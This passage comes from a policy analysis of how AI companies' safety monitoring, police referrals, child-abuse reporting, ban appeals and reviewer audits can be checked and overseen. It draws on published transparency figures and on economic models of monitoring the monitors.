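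| Precision of referrals | 19% | 2% |

The looser standard brings five more dangerous people to police attention, along with 750 more people who weren't planning an attack, or 150 for each additional attacker. Preventing five attacks could easily justify 750 short conversations with a police officer. It is harder to say whether it would justify 750 armed raids, and the company doesn't control which of these the police choose. If a police force has to investigate too many weak warnings, it will also start to take strong ones less seriously.

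Some of the 750 would be writers, but a case in Massachusetts suggests that reviewers can't exempt everyone who mentions a story. A teenager there is charged with killing his mother and brother, and a not-guilty plea has been entered. Prosecutors told the court that he had used the internet and ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to The Next Web's *A Massachusetts teen is charged with killing his mother and brother*. The exchanges are not public, so we can't judge whether a reviewer could have distinguished them from fiction.

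Very few people who write about murder commit one, though, so a standard that treats violent fiction as a warning sign will mostly flag harmless writers. To refer the thriller writer, the reviewer should have to name supporting evidence outside the story, such as a grievance against someone who works in the real building. A detailed, dark plot shouldn't be enough on its own.

People in distress are the other large group at risk. Particle News summarises the case of a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. In April 2026 the FBI alerted the French authorities, and a police tactical unit arrested him. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalised against his will after being in custody. It is unclear whether OpenAI had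 reported him.

One can read the Strasbourg case as a false alarm or as a way an ill man got treatment, but a tactical unit is a frightening way to reach someone in a crisis. People who learn that such messages can lead to a police visit may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including people it would have referred to a helpline. OpenAI has gentler options. It may notify parents with linked accounts when it detects that a teenager is in acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Neither option helps much when the danger is to a stranger, but they may spare some distressed users a police visit.

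### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company's post left out: the countries and agencies involved, the split between threats to particular people and broader plots, the number of arrests or charges, figures for any earlier quarter, and the number of users or conversations the referrals came from.

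Without those details, nobody can tell from the number whether human review is working. Two hundred referrals might include 150 people who were about to attack someone, or only five. If the count rises to 400 the next quarter, the cause could be more violence, more users, a better monitor or a looser standard. A count of referrals also leaves out people like Van Rootselaar, whom reviewers considered but did not refer.

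OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases. One involves a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Diniz (2026) reported it for BBC News Brasil in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, and InternetUA published a later version of the BBC's reporting in *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026).

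For almost two months the farmer sent ChatGPT messages that, according to police, described a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police received the information three days before they arrested him on 19 June. They believed he meant to act by 20 June. In his house they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said officers confirmed everything the platform had reported when they arrived.

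The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. The BBC reported that he had not been charged and that investigators were still looking into whether he had taken any practical step, such as contacting a hired killer. Brazilian law generally treats a crime as committed only once someone begins to carry it out. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation, so it doesn't clear him.

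His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, argues that his client was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and that if this were a crime everyone would have to go to prison. That objection concerns criminal guilt, but a company can reasonably warn the police about a danger before there is any crime to prosecute. Pessi's other objection, that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, is harder to answer, and Andrade confirms that the replies were missing. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the full exchange would show whether the chatbot had merely responded or had steered the conversation. OpenAI did not explain the omission to the BBC.

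Another lawyer, Patricia Peck, thinks a company may have a duty to act once a conversation indicates a particular victim, available means and an immediate risk. Her test is close to OpenAI's old criteria, which required a target, means and timing. If the police account is right, the farmer's messages probably met her test, so we can learn little from the case about referrals that would happen only under the current, looser criteria.

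The case also cannot be one of the 200, because the police arrested him in June and OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. The second case, which involves a man in Florida, probably predates the quarter as well. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* places him in South Palm Beach. He told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. By mid-August he had received a sentence of eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The two cases are decent evidence that a referral can lead the police to someone worth investigating, but they don't show what the third quarter's referrals achieved.

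OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with a new edition every six months. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company hasn't listed any metrics. These figures would allow outsiders to check it:

| Figure | What a reader could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts flagged for violence, then the number that people reviewed, investigated in depth, banned and referred | Where cases drop out, and how many flags nobody read |
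| Referrals by country, receiving agency and kind of threat | Whether the company reports users in some countries more readily |
| Referrals in which the user had stated a target, means and timing, and those in which the user had not | How many referrals come from the looser criteria |
| What the police did within six months, with "unknown" as a category | How often a referral led to a visit, a search, a charge or nothing |
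| Time from the first violating message to the flag, the decision and the referral | Whether warnings reach the police early enough to be useful |
| Share of decisions that a second reviewer would have changed, in each direction | How far the outcome depends on who reads the case |
| Known attacks by users whom the company had flagged but not referred | The misses of human review |
| The same figures for earlier periods, with the dates of rule changes | Whether a rise reflects more danger or a different rule |

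OpenAI already publishes a breakdown of this kind for government requests. Between July and December 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. One of ten emergency requests led to disclosure. But OpenAI publishes only one rounded total for the reports it sends to the police on its own initiative.

### Reports of child abuse material

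Reports of child abuse material are far more common than referrals for violence. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content, in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. That is about 700 a day, compared with two or three a day for violence. The law partly explains the difference. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, while Canada has no law requiring AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web.

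At this volume, small error rates produce many mistakes. If 1% of the reports concerned lawful images, such as a family's holiday photographs, more than 1,200 people could have come under suspicion of a very serious crime within six months. If each report takes ten minutes to assess, assessing them all would take about 21,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 20 people full-time for the half-year. Unusable reports therefore leave investigators less time for the rest.

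OpenAI's totals don't show how many reports were usable. The company should count matches with known images separately from material that a classifier judged to be new, because classifiers make mistakes that hash-matching mostly avoids. It should also count the reports whose content an employee viewed before sending them. Then it should ask investigators whether each report in a random sample identified a suspect, contained enough context, repeated something already known or concerned lawful material. A sample of 400 would give the percentage of reports in each category to within about five percentage points.

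Andrade's comments on the Brazilian threat case suggest what such a survey might find. He considered the referral accurate and urgent, but it lacked half of the conversation. The same omission could weaken a child abuse report when the suspected offence is what a user asked the chatbot to write or do, because an investigator would need to know whether the chatbot complied. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for investigators. Better detection will probably lead to more reports, making it more important to learn which ones help.

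### How to check the reviewers

The basic check is a blind second review. As with reference labels, a second person judges the same material under the rule in force at the time, without knowing what the first reviewer decided or what the user did afterwards. An overseer has to draw cases from every kind of decision, because a sample of referrals alone would miss accounts that were never referred, such as Van Rootselaar's.

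Suppose a company's reviewers make 22,500 decisions about violence in a quarter. A reasonable plan might be:

| First decision | Cases in the quarter | Cases for second review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissed the flag | 20,000 | 1,000 at random |
| Banned the user without further investigation | 2,000 | 500 at random |
| Investigated in depth but did not refer | 300 | All |
| Referred | 200 | All |

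At half an hour each, these 2,000 reviews take 1,000 hours, or about two people's full-time work. If the second reviewers would have referred five of the 500 banned users, the best estimate is that the company should have reported 20 of all 2,000 banned users, with a plausible range of about 7 to 46. If they found no such case among the 1,000 dismissed flags, then by the rule of three, up to 60 of the 20,000 dismissed users could still have warranted a referral.

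The second review of a referral should come before anyone contacts the police, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. This is because a company can't undo a police raid the way it can lift a mistaken ban. The second reviewer should also read the company's draft message to the police and check that it includes the chatbot's replies, the surrounding conversation and any sign that the user was writing fiction.

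When two reviewers disagree about whether to refer a case to the police, the overseer should record which one wanted to refer it. If second reviewers mostly want to refer cases that first reviewers let go, the company is probably missing dangerous people, or the guidance is leading the two groups to different decisions. Disagreements split evenly in both directions suggest that the guidance is unclear.

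Comparing the escalation rates of reviewers who are assigned cases at random takes less work than having cases read twice. Each reviewer should see roughly the same mix of cases. Suppose one reviewer escalates 6 of 300 cases and a colleague escalates 24 of 300. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide, so at least one of them is applying the rule differently from the rest of the team. The overseer still has to read some of their cases to find out which. The overseer can also test both reviewers with planted cases whose correct answers are known.

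Disputed cases need a written record. Each reviewer should enter a recommendation before the group discusses the case, since people tend to agree with a senior colleague. If a manager overrules a recommendation to refer, the record should give the manager's name and reasons, and the case should go automatically to a specialist outside the manager's team within a day. With such a record, OpenAI could have shown whether leadership overruled its reviewers in June 2025, which the public now has to judge by comparing three retellings of one newspaper story.

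Speed should also be measured, separately for each handoff of a case. In Brazil the state police acted within three days and, by their own account, with one day to spare. It isn't public how long the warning spent at OpenAI, the FBI and the Brazilian justice ministry. If the monitor flagged the farmer's first messages, most of two months passed before anyone arrested him. The monitor was slow and human review was quick if only his last messages were flagged. The company can time the steps up to the referral from its own logs and ask the police how long the later steps took.

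Cases that the company did not refer to the police need a further check, because a second reviewer reading the same conversations can miss the same things as the first. After any publicly reported attack, the company should look for accounts belonging to the named attacker, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. For each account, it should establish whether the monitor flagged it, whether a person read the flag, and what that person decided. Too few attackers will have used the service for this check to produce a miss rate, but it can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to test for, such as a banned user who comes back.

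The company should keep a log of what happens in the cases it refers. Someone should ask the receiving agency for an update after one month and again after six. The direct contact point that OpenAI agreed to set up with the Canadian police would make this easier. The log should record events, such as a visit, a search, a weapon found, a charge, a hospital admission or a dropped case, rather than "success" or "failure". The entry for the Brazilian farmer would read "arrest, 54 days in custody, no charge as of September 2026, contact ban, forensic results pending". This detail is needed because the arrest alone would look like a foiled murder, and the release without charge like a false alarm.

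Outcomes are better for judging the rule than the reviewer. A reviewer who correctly applied a strict rule in June 2025 may have decided not to report someone who later killed, and one who correctly applies a loose rule will report many people who were never going to hurt anyone. If second reviewers agree with the original decisions but the log shows harm after cases nobody referred, the company should reconsider the rule before retraining staff.

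## What appeals and complaints reveal about errors

Appeals can expose mistakes that any number of staff would make from the messages alone, because users can supply evidence that reviewers lack. A second reviewer at the company sees only the conversation, but a thriller writer, for example, can show the manuscript in an appeal. Appeals are much less useful for counting mistakes, because appeal figures cover only the decisions that somebody contested.

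### What a working appeal needs

Users can't appeal a company's action until they know about it. For example, nobody could contest the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. A notice should state the action, its date and how to object.

The notice should also give a reason that the user can answer. If it tells the thriller writer only that the account broke the usage policy, the writer has to guess which of several hundred messages led to it. If it names the rule against planning violence and the conversation about guards' shifts, the writer can send the chapter in which a character learns those shifts. The company can do this without publishing its threshold. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms to justify their content decisions in a "statement of reasons", as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes.

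Someone who did not make the first decision should judge the case, since the first reviewer has already read the messages as a threat. If a language model made that decision, a closely related model does not count as a new reviewer. The DSA allows automated moderation, but platforms should have qualified staff to keep decisions on complaints fair and unbiased, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*.

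When an appeal succeeds, undoing the error usually takes more than reopening the account. A warning left on the record can make another ban more likely, and the company may have banned the user's other accounts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Romanian user whom TikTok had suspended for hate speech. The Centre, which rules on disputes between users and social media platforms, found that the user's post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the "strike" against the account, and TikTok did so.

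Anthropic's process meets some of these requirements. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Banned users can delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data, which limits the harm from a mistaken ban. But on that page Anthropic doesn't promise a specific reason, a new reviewer or a deadline, and it warns that replies are slower than normal.

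### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic publishes its ban and appeal counts on its Transparency Hub web page (Anthropic, 2026). From July to December 2025, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The July 2026 update adds the first half of 2026, and the February and August 2025 editions cover the two earlier half-years.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
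| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic issued 1.45 million bans and granted 3.3% of appeals. The reversals amounted to 0.12% of bans. That figure is closer to a minimum for the share of bans that were wrong, because some wrongly banned users may not have appealed and Anthropic may not have recognised every mistake. The 3.3% rate would apply to all bans only if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, in which case about 47,000 bans were mistakes.

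People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. A novelist who has lost months of notes has a strong reason to appeal, while someone running 500 spam accounts may just open 500 more. If wrongly banned users were four times as likely to appeal as correctly banned users, only about 12,000 bans were wrong. But some wrongly banned users don't appeal, because they never see the notice or are too embarrassed about the conversation to ask a stranger to reread it.

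Appeal reviewers can also repeat the original mistake. If they recognised only one wrong ban in three, the 52,000 appeals would have included 5,100 wrong bans instead of 1,700. If unappealed bans were wrong as often, the total number of wrong bans would be about 142,000. Anthropic's published counts fit a total of 12,000 equally well.

The first half of 2026 looks worse. Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully, handled appeals more carefully, or made one large mistake and reversed it in bulk. The page gives no breakdown to show which. The overturn rate may also be too low, because Anthropic counts appeals received, not appeals decided. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided, Anthropic reversed about 14% of those it had decided.

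The 2026 editions list violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries among the grounds for action. A user banned for their location may never have triggered a content monitor, so an overseer can't attribute all 42,000 reversals to the monitors. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals for each ground.

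### High precision beside a high overturn rate

Social media platforms reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions. In their EU reports for the second half of 2025, LinkedIn reported overturning about 69%, TikTok 46%, Instagram 40% and Facebook 30%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that companies across all platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed.

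TikTok nevertheless stated that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", Social Media Today reports. Both TikTok figures can be true. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000,000 videos and 24,000 of the removals are wrong, which gives a precision of 97.6%. Suppose also that users appeal half of the wrong removals and about 1.4% of the correct ones, and that TikTok judges every appeal correctly.

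| | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Wrong removals** | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| **Correct removals** | 14,000 | 962,000 | 976,000 |
| **Total** | 26,000 | 974,000 | 1,000,000 |

TikTok reverses 12,000 of 26,000 appeals, or 46%. Another 12,000 wrong removals stay in place because nobody contests them.

This explanation requires users to appeal wrong removals about 35 times as often as correct ones. In general, if *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *v* is the overturn rate and *k* is how many times likelier users are to appeal a wrong decision, then

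*v* ÷ (1 − *v*) = *k* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

provided that the appeal reviewers make no mistakes. Meta's figures give a much lower *k*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Combined with overturn rates of 30% and 40%, those figures imply a *k* of roughly four. If *k* were also four at TikTok, a 46% overturn rate would mean a precision of only about 82%. This is a rough comparison, since Meta's precision is global and the overturn rates are European, and users of the two services may behave differently. But it is a good reason to ask how TikTok arrived at 97.6%.

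TikTok has changed its definition of accuracy before. Its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 based accuracy on appealed videos and ads that TikTok did not reinstate, and gave a figure of about 94%. The report for the last quarter of that year counted every item for which the original decision "was upheld or maintained", and gave a figure of 98.6%. If "maintained" includes decisions that nobody appealed, some or all of the increase came from the new definition.

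TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. It isn't clear whether that figure or the later 97.6% uses the 2023 definition. If the 97.6% does, TikTok reversed 2.4% of its decisions on appeal, and the figure doesn't measure errors in decisions that nobody appealed. The same method would give Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025 an accuracy rate of 99.88%, and would give 100% to any company with no appeal form.

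The ranking of platforms is just as hard to interpret. LinkedIn's 69% might come from careless first decisions or from conscientious appeal reviewers. The ranking also depends on how easily users can appeal. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging decisions do not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. An overseer should never set a target for the overturn rate, because staff can meet a low target by rejecting appeals.

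### Appeals to an outside body

EU users can also take disputes with a platform to a certified out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre covers six social media services and no AI chatbots, but the figures from its first full year are a useful warning for anyone designing outside appeals for AI services.

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre made 10,285 decisions. It received the disputed content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 7,378 the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Users won 88% of all cases, including the defaults, but most of those wins are not evidence that the platform was wrong.

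Disputes about account suspensions were the hardest to review. People sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible ones, and platforms provided the content in fewer than 150. Sometimes platforms replied that they couldn't find it, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review. An AI company would face the same problem if it deleted the conversations behind a ban before the time for appeals ran out, so it should keep all of them, along with the monitor's output.

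Selection also affects the Centre's results. It overturned 63% of decisions to leave reported content up, but more than 1,000 of the disputes over these decisions came from three organisations that specialise in hate speech and chose what to submit. The overturn rate would probably be lower for ordinary users' reports.

An overseer can learn more from comparing overturn rates across rules than from the overall rate. On drugs, weapons and other restricted goods, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals and none of the 19 decisions to leave content up, which suggests that platforms apply that rule too strictly. On hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up, so platforms seem to err in both directions, and moving a threshold would not fix that. One of the three organisations, digiQ, reported hate speech in Slovak and won 84% of its reviewed disputes,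 so the platforms' monitors may be missing a lot in that language.

The Centre took 65 days on average to decide, and platforms don't have to comply. After more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Its funding may also invite objections. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes that the Centre began with a grant from the trust that administers the Meta-funded Oversight Board, and RTÉ (2025) reports that platforms would fund its later work through a fee for each case. These fees give the Centre a reason to want more cases, though not necessarily to favour either side.

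### Complaints about what the monitor missed

A banned user can appeal, but when a monitor lets a harmful reply through, any complaint usually has to come from a user the reply upset, a parent who finds it later, or a researcher. Complaints about harmful replies that the monitor missed therefore mostly concern harms that distress the person using the chatbot.

Companies may also leave the complaints they receive unanswered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes how researchers created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders, and sometimes had to work around the chatbot's reluctance to answer. The next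 day they reported the 20 most harmful replies separately, choosing the matching category on the form for each. They then monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks.

OpenAI replied once to the 20 reports, after seven days. The reply did not identify which report it was answering, address the harmful content or offer a next step. It would have been a poor response to a real child or parent, whichever report it was answering.

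The test is too small to show how often OpenAI answers complaints in general. Even if the 20 reports had been independent, one reply would be consistent with a true response rate anywhere up to about 25%. They weren't independent, because they all came from one account on one day, and OpenAI's system may have merged them and answered once. CCDH also used its own definition of harm to choose which AI replies to report, so some may not have broken OpenAI's rules. It measured only whether OpenAI wrote back, and staff could have acted on the reports without telling the user, or replied and changed nothing. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI.

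A company could test how it handles complaints by planting some, just as it plants test conversations. It might send 100 complaints over a month from unrelated accounts, in several languages, half about real violations and half unfounded. The overseer would record whether each one got an answer, how long that took and whether the decision was right. For the real violations, the overseer would also check whether the monitor now catches similar conversations.

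When the company confirms a complaint, staff should trace the error to its cause. The monitor may never have read the conversation, it may have scored the conversation below the threshold, or it may have flagged the conversation correctly and a reviewer dismissed the flag. These failures need different fixes, and retraining the classifier would fix only the second.

### Re-reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

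To learn how many bans are wrong, the company has to check some that nobody contested. Meta does this for content it removes from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people relabel samples of removed content as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third breaks any tie. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision, the share of removals that were correct, averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures are lower than TikTok's 97.6% but more informative, because they include mistakes that users never challenged.

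About one in ten of Meta's removals in the third quarter of 2025 was an error. Meta also presented these mistakes in a gentler way, as less than 0.1% of all content on the two services. That share is small mainly because most posts break no rule.

An AI company could check its bans the same way. The table combines Anthropic's counts for the second half of 2025 with invented sample results.

| Bans | Number | Re-reviewed at random | Found wrong | Estimated wrong bans |
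| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appealed and reversed | 1,700 | – | – | 1,700 |
| Appealed but not reversed | 50,300 | 500 | 40 | about 4,000 |
| Never appealed | 1,398,000 | 1,000 | 10 | about 14,000 |

In this example, about 19,700 bans were wrong, or 1.4%. Bans that nobody appealed were the least likely to be wrong but accounted for most of the mistakes. The sample of rejected appeals shows how often appeal reviewers repeat an error, which can't be measured by counting reversals. At half an hour per case, the 1,500 reviews would take 750 hours. The estimate for unappealed bans would still be rough, but its plausible range of about 8,000 to 26,000 is far narrower than the range of 12,000 to 142,000 that fits the appeal counts.

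These reviews should be blind, like second reviews of referrals, and should also hide whether the user appealed. The company needs separate samples for each ground for a ban. Suppose 1,300,000 bans concern location and 0.5% of them are wrong, while 150,000 concern content and 6% are wrong. The overall error rate is about 1.1%, and anyone who applied it to the content bans would estimate 1,600 mistakes instead of 9,000. Meta avoids this error, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025), by measuring precision separately for each type of harm, multiplying by the number of removals of that type and adding up the results.

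When a re-review finds a wrong ban, the company should restore the account without waiting for an appeal, then look for other bans with the same cause. It should do a similar search when its rules change. Meta says it will keep reviewing banned accounts partly to make sure it isn't enforcing policies that no longer exist.

Appeals have the advantage of being faster than samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period". A quarterly average could hide a fault like that, but a sudden rise in appeals can reveal it within a day if someone is watching the daily count.

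## Choosing who does the checking and what they may see

A sudden rise in appeals is useful only if somebody is watching the count, and that person may be careless, overworked or afraid to report bad news. The company can appoint a second person to check the first, but the second may have the same faults. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards a husband hired to watch his wife.

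### Where does the checking stop?

The argument that oversight can never be complete has four premises:

1. Nobody should rely on a monitor that no one has checked.
2. Anyone who checks a monitor also makes judgements, and so is a kind of monitor.
3. No checker can vouch for itself.
4. The number of checkers is finite.

The last checker in any chain is unchecked, so nobody should rely on it, on the checker it approved, or on any other checker down to the content monitor.

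The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed arranging checkers in a circle instead of a chain, so that B checks A, C checks how B does it, and A checks C. Everyone has a checker, but everyone also has some power over the person judging them, so they may agree to go easy on one another.

Such deals can also ruin a chain. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can bargain away a punishment. He finds that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit. This is a worst case, since real reviewers and auditors usually have some conscience. But the result is a good reason to make deals difficult, for example by not telling checkers who will examine their work and by publishing enough for outsiders to examine it too.

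Another reply is that trust comes in degrees, and each extra layer of checking can be much smaller than the one below. Suppose a company's reviewers label 3,000 conversations, an audit firm relabels a fifth of them, a third body relabels a fifth of those, and so on. The total is 3,000 + 600 + 120 + 24 + …, which never exceeds 3,750, or a quarter more than the first layer alone. A sample of 24 is too small to reveal much, so checking can reasonably stop at the third layer.

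An overseer can also test a checker on cases with known answers. An overseer who has planted a violation can tell whether the checker missed it, even without having better judgement than the checker.

### Rahman's model of a monitored monitor

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) bases a contract on the idea of known answers. The working paper of the same name (Rahman, 2010) introduces it with a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. She has no time to check his work. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob can collect it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

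To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The formal version has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise, and Robinson has to find out which happened. If checking costs Robinson 1 unit of effort, the owner pays him 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. His expected gain is then:

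- if he checks: μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) − 1 = 1
- if he always reports work: μ × 1/μ = 1
- if he always reports shirking: (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 1

Checking leaves Robinson no worse off than guessing, and raising both payments slightly makes it the better choice.

Suppose a reviewer of flagged conversations will read each one carefully only if doing so earns an extra $1, and 2% of the test cases are planted violations. The contract would pay $50 for each violation caught and $1.02 for each harmless case passed. The reward for catching a violation has to grow as planted violations become rarer, reaching $1,000 if they make up only one case in 1,000. Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have limits.

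The model also implies that the owner loses nothing if the monitor finds a shortcut that no test can detect. Such a shortcut must produce the same reports as real checking, whatever the worker does, so it still reveals when the worker shirks. Shortcuts that change the reports can harm the owner, but they are detectable in principle.

Rahman's contract depends on several assumptions that can fail in practice. One is that the arranged misconduct stays secret. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner said, Robinson can report correctly without checking. Rahman calls this failure to prevent collusion a "notable weakness". Different payments can remove Friday's reason to share the secret for free, but they can't stop Robinson from buying it.

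The owner must also be separate from the people under test. If Robinson owned the business, he would never verify Friday's work, because he would have to pay Friday himself. An AI company has a similar conflict if the managers whose bonuses depend on a monitor's recall also decide when to test it.

Finally, the contract assumes that nobody misbehaves unless told to. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for honestly reporting the mismatch. Chatbot users break rules without being told to, so a company that copied Ann's contract exactly would penalise reviewers for catching real violations. The company should score reviewers only on test cases whose answers it knows, including harmless cases.

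### Five kinds of overseer

Known answers can keep a checker attentive, but someone still has to choose the checker. The main candidates have different strengths.

| Overseer | Independence | Access | Skill | Power to compel change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | Low | Potentially everything | High | Whatever management allows |
| Paid auditor | Depends on who hires and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies, with few specialists | Usually little |
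| Regulator | High from the company, low from the government | Whatever the law allows | Often stretched thin | Orders and penalties |
| Outside researchers | High | Usually only the public product | High in testing, limited on internal systems | Publicity |
| Standing board | Depends on funding and appointments | Mostly what the company tells it | Strong on rights, weaker on engineering | Binding rulings where the company has agreed to them |

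**Internal teams** can read an account's full history, see recent threshold changes and fix a fault within hours. But their employer can overrule them, as some accounts say OpenAI's leadership did before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Separating the team from the business side may help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI company could have its checkers report to the board instead of the managers who run the product.

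**Regulators** can force a company to act. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator had ordered power or water cut off at least once in a year at about a tenth of the factories that Duflo and colleagues sampled. But it was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and a court had introduced private audits because inspections seemed to be failing. An AI regulator might also have too much to check. Governments also have their own interests in what chatbots say and what citizens tell chatbots, which is a reason not to give a regulator unlimited access to private chats.

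**Outside researchers** don't need a company's permission to test its public chatbot. Dai and colleagues detected changes in OpenAI's systems that the company had not announced. But outsiders can't sample private conversations, so they can't measure how many real violations a monitor misses. The Oversight Board argues in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that social media companies should give researchers from around the world data on how automated moderation performs.

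**Standing boards** can keep asking about a case until they find the cause. The Oversight Board, a body of 21 human rights experts when it wrote that paper, examined an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms that a nudity classifier had removed, even though Meta's rules allowed such images. After the Board advised Meta to improve its detection of text in images, Meta changed the system in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the classifier would previously have removed. The Board doesn't say how many of those posts the reviewers kept up.

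In another case, Meta had added a fake nude image of an American public figure to the bank it uses to find copies, but had not added a similar image of an Indian public figure. Meta told the Board that it had relied on press reports, and there had been none about the Indian image. A sample of removed posts would not have revealed the omission, because the image was still online.

A board that hears selected cases can't estimate how often a monitor errs, and its power is limited. Meta must follow its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts but not its recommendations for wider changes, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Meta can refuse a recommendation, but it must respond within 60 days, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that Meta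 had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025.

MediaPost and Social Media Today report that Meta has implemented about 75% of the Oversight Board's recommendations. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but this includes recommendations still in progress and work that Meta says it already does. The share that Meta carried out because of the Board must therefore be lower, unless the record has changed a great deal since.

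Meta also pays for the Oversight Board, and Social Media Today reports that the latest renewal was not certain. The Board criticises Meta publicly, but a board for an AI company would be safer with several years' funding paid in advance. Bell (2026) notes in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that the Board is already seeking influence beyond Meta by testing chatbots. Its rulings would bind an AI company only if that company agreed to them.

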